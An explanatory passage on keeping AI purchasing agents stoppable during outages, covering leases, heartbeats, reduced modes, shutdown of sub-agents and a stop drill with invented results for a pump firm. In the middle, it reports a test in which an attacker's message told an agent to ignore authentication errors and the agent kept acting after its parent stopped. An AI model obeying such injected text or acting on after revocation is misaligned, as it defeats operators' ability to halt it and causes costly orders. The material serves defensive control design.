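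A firm can compare the cost of halting an agent with the expected loss from letting it run unsupervised. In an invented example, a faulty purchasing agent places 240 bad orders in an hour without supervision, and each costs $200 to reverse, for a loss of $48,000. If one unsupervised hour in a thousand goes this badly, the average loss is $48 an hour, so halting makes sense if an hour's delay costs the firm less than that. The risk is probably higher during an outage, because the outage itself can cause an agent to repeat orders.

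The opposite choice might be right for an agent that manages a hospital's oxygen supply. That agent needs a person or a simple automatic system that can take over before it halts.

### Between running and halting

An operator can also let the agent do part of its work:

| When contact is lost | At the pump firm | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the current step | The agent records the order it has just placed and stops | One bad order, already placed |
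| Read only | The agent checks stock and drafts orders for a person to approve | A person approves a bad draft |
| Lower limits | The agent may place five more orders of up to $500 each | $2,500 of bad orders |
| Grace period | The agent works normally for 10 more minutes | 200 bad calls |

For the pump firm, finishing the current step and then working read-only is probably the best combination. This avoids leaving an order unrecorded, and the buyers can quickly approve the sensible drafts once contact returns.

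The ordering machine has to enforce these limits, because a faulty agent may ignore limits that exist only in its instructions. In one of Deochake's tests, an attacker's message told an agent to ignore all authentication errors. The agent kept trying after its parent had stopped, but the services refused all 10 attempts. When the only protection was a safety filter inside the agent's own software, the agent made 20 more successful calls.

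Blycha and colleagues recommend narrowing an agent's scope when shutting it down completely would cause significant losses, and settling the terms in a contract in advance. The pump firm could agree with its main supplier that the supplier will accept only small orders from the agent during an outage.

Software can also include a reduced mode that leaves the agent in place but able to do much less. For an agent on the owner's own machine, OpenClaw's emergency settings block connections from outside, turn off the agent's chat channels and forbid it to run commands. The owner then replaces the passwords and keys the agent used.

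Deochake suggests ways to make an abrupt halt less likely. One is a grace period, which adds its full length to the time a revoked agent can act. Another is to send each heartbeat over two separate connections. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats were lost, this reduced the share of legitimate requests that services wrongly refused from 0.15% to 0.01%. The parent can also hand out heartbeats in advance, but these keep working after the parent stops, so a five-minute supply could let a revoked agent act for about five more minutes.

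When an agent shuts down, it also has to stop any agents it started. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that a main agent pass the shutdown signal to the others, and that each of them have a time limit in case the signal never arrives. It also suggests a cap on how many agents can run at once, which limits the damage if some fail to stop.

The firm also needs a rule for when contact returns. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting what agents are doing, marks an agent as unreachable after 2.5 heartbeat intervals without a signal. When the agent next sends anything, the system accepts whatever status it reports, or marks it as online if it reports none. This works for a status page, but it would be a poor way to decide whether an agent may spend money again.

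*HearthNet* (2026) describes a more careful approach for agents that run a smart home. When an agent fails, the system sorts that agent's tasks into confirmed, in progress and blocked. Another agent needs a new lease to take over a task in progress, and the system rejects commands based on outdated information. At the pump firm, the manager could check which orders had reached suppliers before issuing a new lease.

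### The stop drill

A drill tests whether the people, accounts and machines work together. The pump firm needs a test supplier, which can be a program that accepts orders and ships nothing, and a copy of the agent that buys only from it. The drill has seven steps:

1. Turn off the lease. It could halt the agent before the manager does, which would hide a broken route.
2. Block one provider, for example by having the firewall refuse connections to the CDN.
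3. Have the agent place a bad order and keep going at its normal pace. Start the clock.
4. Let the duty manager respond with only the alerts and instructions she would have in a real emergency.
5. Record when the alert arrived, when she sent the stop command, and every order that the test supplier received afterwards.
6. Restore the provider, and watch for late orders until every token has expired.
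7. Repeat with the next provider, and finally test the lease by itself.

The test supplier's log matters most, because the console may show that the agent has stopped while orders are still reaching the supplier. Dehghantanha includes "Time-to-Contain" among proposed security metrics for agents. In this drill, the operator could measure it from the first bad order to the last one the supplier accepts.

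The pump firm might require that:

- an alert reaches the manager within 5 minutes
- she sends the stop command within 15 minutes of the first bad order
- no more than one order arrives after the command
- the agent stays off when the provider returns, until she restarts it

Invented results from a first drill might look like this, with times counted from the first bad order:

| Provider blocked | Alert | Stop command | Route | Orders after the command | Result |
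|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 minute | 4 minutes | Console | 1 | Pass |
| CDN | 1 minute | 9 minutes | Stored lab key | 1 | Pass |
| Identity provider | 1 minute | 11 minutes | Stored lab key | 1 | Pass |
| Office suite | 2 minutes, by text | 6 minutes | Console | 0 | Pass |
| Lab, for the manager only | 1 minute | 14 minutes | Ordering machine switched off | 0 | Pass |
| Network company, after the first order | 1 minute | 5 minutes | Console | 2, when the tunnel returned | Fail |
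| Cloud company | None | None | None | No command after 30 minutes | Fail |

The cloud company's failure stopped the text alerts because the rule that triggers them runs in the same cloud. The firm could fix this by having the ordering machine count orders itself and send the text over a mobile connection. In the network company test, two orders waited somewhere until the tunnel returned, so the firm could make the ordering machine refuse any order more than a minute old.

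The lab test passed, but the agent's loop kept running. The manager would still have to interrupt the session once she could reach the lab.

The firm should also try things that ought to fail. AWS recommends trying the emergency login without its second proof of identity, because teams that skip this test can discover months later that the login never required it. The firm could also send an order with an expired lease, and have a colleague phone the guard and give the wrong name.

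Blocking a provider at the firm's firewall reproduces only part of a real outage. When the firm blocks its CDN, the identity provider can still reach it, so if it depends on the CDN, it will keep working in the drill but could fail in a real outage. If the firm knows that two providers share a cloud, it should block both at once. The drill will not reveal links the firm doesn't know about, which is another reason to keep a switch in the building.

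Microsoft recommends testing emergency accounts at least every 90 days and whenever the responsible staff change. According to Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts*, organisations that skip these tests may find out in a crisis that the keys have expired or the alerts do not work. The pump firm should also repeat the drill when it changes a provider or gives the agent a new tool, since a tool that connects directly to a supplier would bypass the ordering machine.
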